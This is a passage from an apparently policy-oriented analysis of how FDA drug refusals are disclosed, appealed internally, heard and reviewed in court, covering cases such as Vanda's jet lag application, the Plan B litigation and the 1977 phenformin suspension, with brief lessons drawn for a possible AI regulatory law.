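Because the letters were confidential, people usually had to rely on the company's account. US securities law requires companies to disclose information that investors would probably consider important, so many issued a press release when the FDA turned down a drug. In a 2015 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, compared those announcements with the letters.

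The researchers had access to the original letters. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) describes their sample as 61 complete response letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 for new drug applications and 13 for biological products. The researchers divided the letters into 687 separate statements of the FDA's reasons, classified them by subject, and checked whether the company's press release contained a matching statement.

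Only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters (14%) had a match in a company press release. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for 13 more the release matched nothing in the letter. The rate was only slightly higher for the most important subjects, efficacy (16%) and safety (15%).

A low count does not in itself show that companies misled anyone, since a company could fairly leave a minor labelling request out of a short press release. Other omissions the study found are harder to excuse. The FDA called for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 letters, and in 13 of those cases the company did not mention it. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

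The FDA later approved 25 of the 61 drugs in selected data from the Pink Sheet (2015), a trade publication. Under the old publication rules, approval would bring the earlier letters into the approval files. The other 36 applications were still pending or had been withdrawn. For 18 of the 61 drugs, an advisory committee had favoured approval before the FDA sent its letter. Such committees usually meet in public, so outsiders could hear experts support a drug and then had to rely on the company to explain why the agency disagreed.

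Because the letters were confidential, Lurie and his colleagues published only totals that did not identify a company or drug. Nobody outside the agency could check how they had matched the statements. Karst and Torrente, who write for a blog on FDA law, treated the study as the next step in an FDA campaign to release the letters.

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA declined to file their applications. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these letters. The companies announced 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave, or 5%. Moderna was therefore unusual in publishing its letter about the influenza vaccine. Scientific deficiencies made up 84.5% of the reasons, which supports the concern that at this early stage officials judge an application's evidence as well as its completeness.

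### The FDA starts publishing its letters

On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters for applications from 2020 to 2024. It cited the 2015 study and argued that companies often misrepresented its decisions and repeated one another's mistakes. But all the letters were for products the agency had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the vast majority were already in the approval files on the FDA's website, so the release mainly made them easier to find.

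The second batch, on September 4, contained 89 letters issued since 2024 for applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025) write in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters. The batch included a letter to Replimune about a refusal that Fierce Biotech's *FDA moves to publish drug rejection letters in real time* called high-profile. The FDA promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. It would keep the companies' names but remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information.

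Arnold & Porter argued that the new policy broke section 314.430. It also found the redactions inconsistent, with some letters still revealing confidential information. The firm added that even a heavily redacted reference to a factory inspection could alarm investors who lacked the context. It advised companies to mark sensitive material clearly and keep a written record of their objections. RAPS reports that one of the firm's lawyers, Eva Temkin, later told an industry conference that the releases also violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

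Makary, then the commissioner, suggested that the letters contain the FDA's own thinking. That is reasonable when officials criticise a trial's design in general terms, but they can hardly explain that a trial failed without referring to its results, which come from the application. The FDA also relied on Executive Order 14303, in which the president told agencies to release scientific information that affects important public or private decisions. But an executive order does not by itself repeal a regulation, and an agency ordinarily must follow its regulations until it amends them.

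The objection is strongest for a pending application, especially one the company has never announced. It is weaker once a company has abandoned its drug, since the safety and effectiveness data are then available by statute to anyone who asks. Supporters of publication also recognize the legal difficulty. Lurie said in 2015 that releasing the letters would probably require a change in the regulations. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, which he later led, recommends such a change and thinks Congress may have to amend the statute too.

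Redaction takes staff as well as legal authority. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, reports that in 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, without result. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported the idea at his confirmation hearing but did not carry it out. He later said the obstacle was the number of people needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections.

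In April 2026 an unnamed drug company filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to change its practice. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that the company called the releases unlawful and asked the agency to stop them. It also asked the agency to notify a company before publishing a letter and allow it ten days to contest the disclosure. This notice period would let companies catch redaction errors and would preserve most of the benefit of publication, but it would add to the work that worried Gottlieb. An AI law could settle these points in advance by specifying what officials must publish, what they must remove and how long a developer has to object, though it would need separate rules for dangers that must themselves stay secret.

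The FDA suspended the releases after receiving the petition and confirmed the pause in July. Days later, on July 10, it posted 14 more letters, the oldest dating from April 23, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October that would "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner to publish letters. The plan suggests that the agency had some doubt about its existing legal authority.

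Publication seems to have changed what companies disclose. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts say companies have become more forthcoming about refusals since July 2025. This is only their impression, but researchers outside the FDA could now check it by using the published letters to repeat Lurie's comparison.

It is uncertain whether the FDA will release new complete response letters. On October 2, 2026, the agency committed itself in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) to being "as forthcoming as possible" about the scientific basis for its decisions. By November 12 it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

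## How can a company contest a refusal inside the FDA?

A company that disagrees with a complete response letter can contest it within the FDA before going to court. It normally starts with the reviewers who turned the drug down and then appeals to their superiors. During this process, it can ask the agency to consult outside experts. It can also demand a formal evidentiary hearing as soon as it has the letter, without first trying these other steps.

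| Step | Who decides | On what material | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with reviewers | The division that reviewed the drug | The application and any new analysis the company brings | Usually within 30 days of the request if the product is stalled |
| Formal dispute resolution | The supervisor of the official who decided, then higher officials in turn | The existing file | Goal of 30 days at each level |
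| Advisory committee | Outside experts advise, but the FDA decides | Papers and presentations from both sides | No fixed deadline |
| Formal evidentiary hearing | A presiding officer, then the commissioner | Documents, written testimony and cross-examination | Should begin within 120 days of the hearing notice |

Most disputes over a drug never leave the FDA. However, appeals to the courts attract far more attention than appeals within agencies, as Golden (2020) points out in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration*.

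### Reviewers and their superiors

The FDA expects a company to raise a scientific or medical dispute with the official who made the decision before appealing, according to RAPS (2015). After a complete response letter, this usually means meeting with the review division, the group responsible for that type of disease. The company can present a new analysis or ask which of the listed defects matter most. Reviewers can then change their minds without anyone overruling them, and if they don't, the company has lost only a few weeks.

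If the meeting fails, the company can file a formal dispute resolution request. Under 21 CFR 10.75, a company can take any FDA decision to the supervisor of the employee who made it, according to the FDA web page *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*. Section 314.103 covers disputes over new drug applications. A company that loses can appeal to the next official up, as far as the director of the FDA's drug centre. RAPS lists complete response letters, clinical holds and rejected brand names among the decisions a company can appeal. A company cannot appeal the FDA's advice, because advice is not a regulatory action.

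The supervisor works from the material already in the agency's file. If the company submits new information, the FDA sends the matter back for the lower level to reconsider. A dispute request therefore suits a company that thinks the reviewers misread its evidence, while a company with new data does better to resubmit its application. Under its fee agreements with industry, the FDA aims to answer 90% of these appeals within 30 days, which is much faster than a second full review.

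During an appeal, the company can also ask the FDA to put the scientific question to an advisory committee. The drug statute requires the agency to have a procedure for such requests, but officials may turn them down. Vanda Pharmaceuticals, which submitted the jet lag application, complained that the FDA had refused its repeated requests for a committee on tradipitant, its drug for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly (HCPLive, 2024).

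### How often appeals succeed

*Formal Dispute Resolution* (Torrente and Kaur, 2018) cites the FDA's own analysis of appeals to its drug centre from 2003 to 2014. The centre accepted 140 appeals for review, granted 23 (16%) and denied 117. In fiscal years 2011 to 2014, it granted five and denied 55, a success rate of 8%, according to RAPS's *Industry Conflicts With FDA*. Appeals seem to have become harder to win, though the two sources may define an appeal differently and the numbers are small. Companies submitted 29 requests in fiscal 2014, and the FDA accepted about four in five for review.

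These figures can't show whether senior officials defer too readily to their staff. The success rate would also be low if the reviewers were usually right, or if most appeals were weak because companies with stronger evidence had already persuaded the division.

Torrente and Kaur argue that a denial often helps the company anyway. Pink Sheet's *Tired Of Winning* gives the example of Agile Therapeutics, the developer of a contraceptive patch. The FDA rejected Agile's appeal over how well the patch stuck to the skin but suggested a study that could settle the point, and it approved the patch in 2020. So an official can uphold a refusal and still reduce what the company has to do next. Torrente and Kaur rely on their experience, not a count, and as lawyers who advise on appeals, they have some interest in encouraging appeals. Still, their argument is a reason not to treat the 84% as the share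 of appeals that were a waste of time.

### The right to a hearing

The formal evidentiary hearing differs from the other steps because the company and the FDA's drug centre argue as opposing parties. After the agency publishes its notice of opportunity for a hearing, the company has 30 days to request one. If a hearing follows, the drug statute requires it to begin within 120 days of the notice, unless both sides agree otherwise.

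Part 12 of the FDA's regulations governs the hearing. A presiding officer, normally an administrative law judge, takes written testimony and allows cross-examination. Administrative law judges work for a government agency, but the law protects them from interference in individual cases. The company still has to prove that its drug is safe and effective. The judge issues an initial decision, which either side can challenge before the commissioner, so the FDA still makes the final decision. But the commissioner then has to address a record that the company helped to make and findings by someone who did not work on the refusal.

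Few companies have reached this stage, because the FDA can refuse to hold the hearing. To get one, a company must submit material showing "a genuine and substantial issue of fact". If it conclusively appears that no such issue exists, the FDA denies the hearing and the application together. Its regulations have allowed this procedure, called administrative summary judgment, since 1970. It resembles a court deciding a lawsuit without a trial.

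A disagreement qualifies only if it is about a material fact, meaning one that could change the outcome, and not about law or policy. A company that argues that its questionnaire accurately measures the benefit to patients is disputing a fact, but if it argues that the FDA should accept a smaller benefit, it is disputing policy.

The Supreme Court approved this procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). The 1962 amendments had applied the new effectiveness requirement to drugs that had gone on sale earlier on proof of safety alone. The FDA had to withdraw those that lacked evidence of effectiveness, and manufacturers asked for hearings. The statute provided for "due notice and opportunity for hearing", but the Court held that Congress could not have meant to require a hearing when the company's own papers showed that it could not win. Automatic hearings, many of them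 futile, would have kept the agency from removing ineffective drugs from the market.

The Court still ruled for Hynson on its own drug, because a majority of the justices thought the company had submitted enough evidence to justify a hearing. The case let the FDA reject hopeless claims without a hearing, but it also showed that courts could review how the agency used that power. In drug law, the words "opportunity for a hearing" do not guarantee a hearing, which matters to any legislator who borrows them for an AI law.

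Under later decisions, judges defer most to the FDA when a company has failed to meet a precise requirement in the regulations. If the agency relies on a general standard, such as the demand for adequate and well-controlled investigations, it must show that the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient", as Judge Garcia explained in the opinion on Vanda's jet lag application.

### Vanda's jet lag application

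In October 2018, Vanda applied for approval of tasimelteon, which it sells as Hetlioz, to treat jet lag. The drug centre sent a complete response letter in 2019. Officials wrote that they could not see how Vanda's main measures captured the sleep disturbance typical of jet lag, and that Vanda had not measured other important aspects of the disorder. They also considered the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale unfit for the purpose. On that scale, people rate how sleepy they feel.

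Vanda then met repeatedly with the agency and filed two formal dispute resolution requests. The officials who handled them agreed with the drug centre and rejected both. In June 2022, about three years after the letter, Vanda asked for an opportunity for a hearing.

According to Vanda, the FDA agreed privately but delayed the process by not publishing the notice in the Federal Register. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz* reports that the company sued in September 2022. The FDA published the notice, *Proposal To Refuse to Approve a New Drug Application Supplement for HETLIOZ*, on October 11. Vanda requested the hearing in November and eventually supported its request with declarations from five experts, but more than a year passed without a decision.

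The FDA took about four years to offer Vanda a hearing, although the statute allows 180 days. The agency's regulations avoid that limit by treating a company that has received a complete response letter as agreeing to a longer review until it resubmits, withdraws or asks for a hearing. BioSpace's *Vanda Slides After FDA Again Rejects Hetlioz For Jet Lag* reports that in January 2024 a federal judge ruled for Vanda on the deadline and ordered the agency to resolve the application or grant a hearing. In its *Vanda PDUFA Complaint* (2026), Vanda Pharmaceuticals draws on that ruling in a broader challenge to the FDA's timetable, and asks a court to invalidate the regulations that extend it.

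The order left the choice to the FDA, which refused both the hearing and the application on February 29, 2024. The principal deputy commissioner signed the decision and found no genuine and substantial issue of fact. Vanda's successful challenge to the delay had therefore led to a final refusal, but this was still useful because Vanda could appeal it to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Vanda argued there that the statute entitles every applicant to a hearing. It cited a sentence in section 505(c) saying that, if the applicant accepts the opportunity for a hearing, the hearing "shall commence" within a set time. The provision on withdrawals that the Supreme Court had interpreted in *Weinberger* has no such sentence. The appeals court rejected Vanda's argument on August 15, 2025. It read the sentence as a rule about when a hearing must start, once the company has shown that one is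 warranted.

The court decided that Vanda had shown this. In the main dispute, over next-day functioning, the FDA had dismissed some of the research cited by Vanda's experts on the grounds that the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese. It had also claimed that people might not understand that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert". The judges found such objections minor or implausible.

The FDA had a better argument that Vanda had not specified some of its secondary analyses in advance. The court accepted that such a flaw could justify a refusal without a hearing if the FDA explained it fully and the company had no real answer. But another expert, Dr. Platt, had combined the results of the three trials and argued that the risk of a false positive was negligible. The FDA's decision mentioned the drug centre's reply to him only in a footnote, and that reply disputed his conclusion without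 identifying a conclusive flaw in it. The court said that many of the FDA's reservations might be valid, but that hearings are meant to resolve disagreements between qualified experts who give detailed reasons.

Vanda lost on its remaining arguments, including a constitutional claim that the deputy commissioner had no authority to issue the decision. It had not made that claim to the FDA first. The court sent the case back to the agency for further proceedings.

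In October 2025, the FDA and Vanda made a deal instead of going straight to a hearing. The FDA would review the application again by January 7, 2026, and Vanda would pause or drop several lawsuits, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*. The FDA also agreed to consider a narrower approval limited to sleep, though the court had said the agency was entitled to ignore that option.

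The second review ended in another complete response letter. Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported that the FDA now acknowledged "positive efficacy" in the trials but did not accept them as evidence about jet lag. The researchers had imitated jet lag by moving people's bedtimes forward by five or eight hours. The FDA thought this differed too much from a real flight, with its lower oxygen pressure, cramped seats, noise and changes of light. Vanda answered that sleep researchers widely accept the method, and that those conditions have nothing to do with the mismatch between body clock and local time that causes jet lag.

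The FDA had partly raised this objection in its 2024 decision, which complained that two of the trials took place in a laboratory, but its lawyers did not press the point in court. The third trial did involve transatlantic travel, but it was small. According to Fierce Pharma, 13 people who took the drug slept nearly three hours longer than 12 who did not. A fair-minded reviewer could therefore worry about each of Vanda's trials. But because the FDA changed its emphasis after losing in court, it looked as though answering one objection would only lead the agency to stress another.

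On March 2, 2026, the commissioner's office granted a hearing. Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Vanda Announces FDA Grants Landmark Hearing for HETLIOZ® in Jet Lag Disorder* (2026) calls it the first drug approval hearing in over 40 years, but the body of the press release puts the gap at "decades—potentially over 40 years", based on public records and historical accounts. The claim covers only hearings under part 12 on whether to approve a drug. In January 2024, the district judge had ordered the FDA to resolve the application or start a hearing. The press release attributes that order to the appeals court, whose opinion contains no such instruction.

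FDA's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request* (2026), published in the Federal Register on June 3, set out the factual issues for the hearing. It set a July 6 deadline for anyone who wished to take part to give notice, scheduled a preliminary conference for July 20 and required the parties to disclose their data by August 3. In late October Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported that the hearing before an administrative law judge was on schedule for December 14 to 18. The company hopes for a favourable recommendation in early 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The commissioner may still have to decide an appeal after that.

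### Whether a rarely granted hearing restrains the FDA

If the drug statute's timetable had applied from the October 2022 notice, Vanda's hearing would have begun by early February 2023, almost four years before it is due. If Vanda is right about the 40-year gap, a generation of FDA officials has refused drugs without facing cross-examination at such a hearing. The prospect of one probably influenced few of their decisions.

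The right to a hearing helped Vanda in court, though. If the FDA had held the hearing and then refused the drug, the judges would have reviewed its findings under the lenient substantial-evidence standard, and the support of a credible expert might have been enough to uphold the refusal. Because the FDA skipped the hearing, it had to show that Vanda's evidence was conclusively deficient, which it couldn't do when a credible expert supported Vanda. The hearing requirement thus makes it risky for officials to dismiss detailed evidence, even if they never expect to hold a hearing. It has gotten Vanda a better answer to its arguments but not an approval.

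Few companies could have waited as long as Vanda, which had other drugs on the market to pay for the dispute. Fierce Pharma reports that sales of Hetlioz, the drug in dispute, fell from a peak of $173 million in 2021 to $77 million in 2024, and that cheaper generic versions have since reduced them further. A hearing eight years after the application would be worthless to a small company with one product and no income.

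The FDA has legitimate reasons to avoid hearings. Preparing testimony takes scientists away from reviewing other drugs, so patients wait longer for those drugs. The agency has struggled even to answer hearing requests. BioWorld reported in April 2025 that a drug centre official, citing staff cuts, had proposed a September 12 deadline for responding to Vanda's request on tradipitant. Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) warns that the jet lag ruling could lead to a surge of challenges, with companies using experts to manufacture factual disputes.

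That fear seems exaggerated. The court upheld the summary judgment procedure, and a company still can't get a hearing with only an expert's general and unsupported assertions. There wouldn't necessarily be many hearings, either. In the FDA scientists' study of first applications, only about a dozen drugs with new active ingredients failed in the first round each year. New uses of existing drugs, such as Vanda's, would add to that total, but most companies have never wanted a hearing.

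Companies usually have more to gain from repairing the application than from appealing. Nearly half of the drugs that failed at first in that study won approval after the company resubmitted. Comparing that with the 16% success rate for appeals somewhat overstates the advantage of resubmission, because companies choose it when the defects in their applications are easy to correct. But a new trial can also supply evidence that an argument can't. If Vanda had started a Phase 3 trial in 2019 that measured next-day functioning after real flights, it could have had results before the FDA refused the hearing in 2024. An appeal makes more sense when the company believes its evidence is already good enough, or when another trial would cost more than the new use would earn.

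Companies may also hesitate to fight officials who will review their next drug. Vanda's experience is somewhat reassuring, since the FDA approved its motion sickness drug in December 2025 and a psychiatric drug early in 2026, during the dispute. But one company's record can't show that the fear is unfounded for others, and the figures on appeals don't show how many companies stayed quiet for this reason.

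The FDA still uses summary judgment to deny hearings. According to PRIA's *FDA Rejects Hearing for Stomach Paralysis Drug Tradipitant*, it denied one for tradipitant in gastroparesis on March 26, 2026, about three weeks after it granted the jet lag hearing. It had also refused a hearing on Hetlioz for insomnia. Vanda has challenged both refusals in the same appeals court, which heard argument in the insomnia case in September 2026 and had not ruled by late October. If the court upholds both, the jet lag decision may turn out to be mainly about how badly the FDA handled one set of experts.

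## What can a court do about a refusal?

Under section 505(h) of the drug statute, a company whose drug the FDA has formally refused can appeal directly to a federal court of appeals, without going through a trial court. The company may choose either the court for the region where it is based or the one in Washington, D.C. Only the Supreme Court can review that court's decision, and it accepts few cases, so most companies would get one chance to persuade judges. The FDA can change or cancel its order until it files the record with the court.

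Under the U.S. Code, an FDA order such as a refusal stays in force during an appeal unless the court specifically suspends it. Suspending a refusal would do little for a company with a new drug, because the company would still lack approval. The rule matters more to a company whose drug is already on sale. In a 1973 case about products containing citrus bioflavonoid, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the FDA had declined to wait for the company's lawsuit and withdrawn the company's approvals.

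### Science, law and explanation

Suppose the FDA refuses to approve a heart drug because some patients showed signs of liver damage. The company replies that the damage was mild, that the FDA has no authority under the statute to demand the extra liver test it wanted, and that the agency ignored a follow-up study. A court would treat each of these complaints differently.

The seriousness of the liver damage is a scientific question. Under substantial-evidence review, judges mostly defer to the FDA on such questions, even when qualified experts disagree. The FDA loses much of that deference if it refuses to hold a hearing, as it did with Vanda's jet lag application.

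Whether the statute allows the FDA to demand the test is a legal question, and courts now defer less to agencies on such questions. For 40 years, courts had to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though the agency's view may inform their decision. If Congress has given the agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable", judges still respect the agency's choices within the limits Congress set.

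The drug statute gives the FDA discretion over some questions but not others. It lets the Secretary add reasons for a clinical hold by regulation, and it calls for safety tests by all methods "reasonably applicable", which leaves the FDA some choice of tests. But it does not let the agency decide whether the words "shall commence" entitle every company to a hearing, and in Vanda's case the judges interpreted those words. If an AI law let officials block models that pose a "catastrophic risk" without defining the term, courts would probably make the final decision on what it meant. Congress could avoid this by expressly telling the agency to define the term.

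*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a paper by the law firm Carlton Fields, presents a 2025 tobacco ruling as a reminder that courts still defer to agencies after *Loper Bright*. The ruling supports that view for scientific and policy judgements. It is weaker evidence that courts will defer to an agency's reading of a statute, because the main dispute was whether the FDA had treated applicants consistently.

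The complaint about the follow-up study concerns the quality of the FDA's explanation. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court looks at the reasons the agency gave when it decided, so the FDA's lawyers cannot save a poorly explained refusal by offering a better reason in court. Challenging the explanation is often the company's most promising argument because it does not require judges to settle the science.

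### When the FDA changes its demands

An applicant may also complain that it followed the agency's advice and was then refused for doing so. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), which concerned flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. A 2009 law requires companies to get the FDA's authorization before they sell a new tobacco product, and a 2016 rule brought e-cigarettes under that law (Hull, Clissold and colleagues, *FDA's Vape Ban Hits the Right Note*, 2025).

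The FDA had said in its guidance to applicants that long-term studies might not be necessary. It then refused the flavoured products because the companies lacked strong evidence, such as a randomised trial or a study following users over time, that these products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi called this a "surprise switcheroo", according to the National Law Review, and set the refusals aside.

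The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers people who seriously relied on the old policy. But a company must first show that the agency had an earlier policy. The justices thought the guidance was too ambiguous and full of caveats to count as a definite position. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) also quotes Justice Alito's opinion on reliance, which gave no weight to companies' beliefs about how strictly an agency would enforce the law.

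The companies' one remaining argument concerned their plans for keeping the products away from minors. The FDA had told applicants that these plans would be important, then refused the applications without assessing them. The agency argued that reading the plans would not have changed the result. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) reports that the justices found fault with the lower court's test for whether such an error is harmless and sent the question back to that court.

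Applicants can therefore rely on a clear commitment, but hedged guidance gives them little protection. Drug companies are better placed than the e-cigarette makers were, because they can get the FDA to agree to a trial's design in writing. A company that ran only one pivotal trial in reliance on Prasad and Makary's article would be in a weak position. An AI regulator would have good reason to hedge its advice on safety tests, because the tests can quickly become outdated. Without something like drug law's written agreements, a developer could spend months on tests that the regulator then rejected.

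### Political interference

Officials may also refuse a product for reasons they do not write down. In a dispute over emergency contraception, a federal judge in New York twice found political interference, under presidents of different parties.

The FDA approved Plan B, a pill that reduces the risk of pregnancy after unprotected sex, as a prescription drug in 1999. Two years later, campaigners filed a citizen petition asking the agency to let women of all ages buy it without a prescription. Advisers to the FDA voted 23 to 4 for such a change in 2003, but the agency did not allow it. In 2006 it removed the prescription requirement for women aged 18 and over. In 2009, a judge found that the FDA had bowed to pressure from the Bush White House. He ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the pill without a prescription and to reconsider the petition for younger girls.

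By December 2011 the FDA was ready to approve a supplemental application for Plan B One-Step, a one-pill version of Plan B, without an age limit. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said the evidence supported approval. But Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered her to deny the application. Sebelius wrote that the company's studies lacked data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant. About a tenth of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11. The FDA denied the citizen petition five days later.

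The judge, Korman, in *Memorandum & Order* (2013), held that both denials were "arbitrary, capricious, and unreasonable". He had several reasons:

- The FDA had told the company that it did not need to enrol a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so the Secretary had faulted the application for data the agency had waived.
- For other drugs, the FDA relied on labels to warn young people. It let shops sell a diet pill meant only for adults without checking the buyer's age.
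- The Secretary had not questioned the evidence on girls aged 13 to 16, and she never explained why they should need a prescription.

Korman also called the Secretary's motive "obviously political". His evidence was weaker than in 2009, when he had traced White House influence through the commissioner's office. Sebelius had given her order openly and signed her reasons. Korman inferred the motive partly from press reports, from the views of scientists who had criticised her and from her failure to give evidence about it. The inference is plausible, but Sebelius may have been sincerely worried about 11-year-olds. Korman could overturn the decision without proving her motive because he found her stated reasons inadequate.

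A defender of Sebelius could add that section 505 gives the power to approve drugs to the Secretary, who answers to an elected president. Korman replied that Congress had entrusted such decisions primarily to the FDA and that the Secretary had delegated her authority to the commissioner. A statute could specify in advance whether a political superior may overrule the regulator, and could require the superior to meet the same standard of evidence.

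The case also shows why it matters what judges are allowed to read. They normally consider only the agency's record, but may go beyond it after a strong showing of bad faith. Korman did so, and learned from the plaintiffs' declarations that the FDA had waived the data on the youngest girls. The agency's letter denying the petition had not mentioned this. Companies rarely know what a minister or presidential aide has told the FDA.

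### What a judge can order

In 2009 the plaintiffs had asked Korman to open sales to all ages immediately, because they did not trust the FDA to reconsider fairly. He did so only for 17-year-olds, because the agency was getting new leaders and he thought Congress had given the remaining decision to the FDA, not a judge.

When a court finds that an agency acted unlawfully, it usually sets the decision aside and sends the matter back to the agency. The agency must correct the error, but it may reach the same result for better reasons. After Vanda won its case over the jet lag drug, for example, the FDA first sent the company another complete response letter.

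A company that gets a refusal overturned in court still has no approval, but if a court sets aside the withdrawal of an approval, the product can return to the market. ELR's case summary *Hess & Clark, Div. of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Admin* (1974) describes one such withdrawal, involving growth-hormone implants for animals. The FDA had withdrawn its approvals without a hearing, and its earlier notices had not made clear what action it was considering. The appeals court cancelled the withdrawals because the company had not had a proper chance to contest them.

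In 2013 Korman went further and ordered the FDA to grant the petition within 30 days, comparing the agency's conduct to a filibuster. The petition was 12 years old. After the 2009 ruling the agency had taken almost three more years to deny it, and it now wanted to start a rulemaking procedure. It had already spent 11 months collecting 47,000 public comments on whether it needed such a procedure for an age limit, and had decided that it did not.

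Judge Korman could order access to emergency contraception without making a scientific judgement. Nobody in the case disputed that the pills were safe and effective, and the FDA's scientists and commissioner had already concluded that girls could use the one-pill version without a doctor. He let the agency limit the change to that version if it believed the two products differed significantly. A company whose drug had failed to convince the FDA's reviewers would be unlikely to get such an order. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*, the government failed to get the ruling put on hold and then dropped its appeal, so no higher court decided whether Korman had gone too far.

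A company that loses in court can still ask the FDA to reconsider in light of new evidence. Under section 505(f), the Secretary must revoke an earlier refusal and approve the drug whenever the facts require it.

### Suspending a drug before a hearing

Once a drug is on sale, by contrast, the FDA must offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval, and patients may go on taking the drug in the meantime. Section 505(e) makes an exception for emergencies, allowing the Secretary to suspend approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The company must then get prompt notice and the opportunity for an expedited hearing. The Secretary cannot delegate this power, so the FDA's commissioner can recommend a suspension but cannot order one.

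Congress gave the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare the power to suspend a drug in 1962, but no Secretary used it until 1977. The first drug suspended was phenformin, a pill that helped some adults with diabetes control their blood sugar without insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those affected. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary to suspend it. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6 and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. On July 25 the Secretary, Joseph Califano, issued a suspension order that gave companies 90 days to end general sales.

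Seven doctors and six patients asked a federal court to block the order. Califano had relied on estimates from the FDA's drug bureau, which Judge Corcoran described in *Memorandum and Order* (1977). The bureau expected 0.125 to 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 users, or four to 60 deaths a month, which implies somewhat under 400,000 users. It thought that 10 to 700 people might die during the ordinary proceedings, which could take another six to twelve months.

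Califano had weighed five factors, and the court accepted them:

1. how severe the harm could be before the ordinary proceedings ended;
2. how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime;
3. the risk to current patients of taking the drug away, given the other treatments available;
4. how likely the FDA was to withdraw the drug at the end of the ordinary proceedings;
5. whether there was another way to protect the public.

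Under the third factor, the Secretary had to consider both the danger of the drug and the possibility that some patients would be worse off without it. The fourth made a suspension hard to justify if the company was likely to win at the hearing.

The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard meant a crisis, and that this could not be one because much of the data had been available for some time. They could point to the Senate's 1962 debates, in which supporters of the power had said that officials should use it only in extreme conditions. Corcoran preferred the approach courts had taken to a similar provision for pesticides. Under that approach, a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the agency could realistically finish its proceedings. The FDA had also understood the size of the risk only after reanalysing the old data.

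Under this test, the scope of the emergency power depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes. If a hearing takes a month, a danger is imminent only if it could cause serious harm within that month, but many more dangers qualify if a hearing takes two years. An agency with slow hearings can use its emergency power more often, so a legislature that wants to reserve that power for exceptional cases has to make the ordinary procedure fast.

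The 90-day delay was the weakest part of the government's case. By the bureau's estimates, between 12 and 180 people could have died during that time if patients had kept using the drug at the same rate. But patients needed time to change treatments safely, and Califano had arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The court found the delay reasonable because the statute says only that the Secretary "may" suspend an approval immediately.

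In *Forsham v. Califano*, Judge Corcoran reviewed the suspension under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and did not decide which experts were right. To block the order temporarily, the plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm, and the judge also weighed the harm to others and the public interest. The patients who would lose their medicine troubled him most, but he gave more weight to the possible deaths. He also rejected the claim that the Constitution required a hearing before the suspension. Seven of the 13 plaintiffs had in any case testified at the FDA's hearing in May or sent written comments to it.

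The court issued its order on October 21, two days before general sales were due to stop. The order left the case open, because the plaintiffs still hoped to disprove the bureau's estimates and the judge thought there were facts to resolve. The full withdrawal hearing, which the FDA had scheduled for October 5, was still in progress. The suspension kept phenformin off general sale while the FDA completed the procedure that would normally have come first. The Tan Sheet's *Diabetes Claim Warnings Signal Spread Of Violative Products* gives 1978 as the year of the ban.

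The Health Research Group later tried the same approach with two arthritis drugs that could cause fatal blood disorders. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that the FDA held a public hearing, but Secretary Margaret Heckler asked for new labelling instead of suspending the drugs. The FDA said it might reconsider if doctors kept prescribing them widely for inappropriate purposes. Califano had rejected new labelling for phenformin because he thought it would reduce use too slowly.

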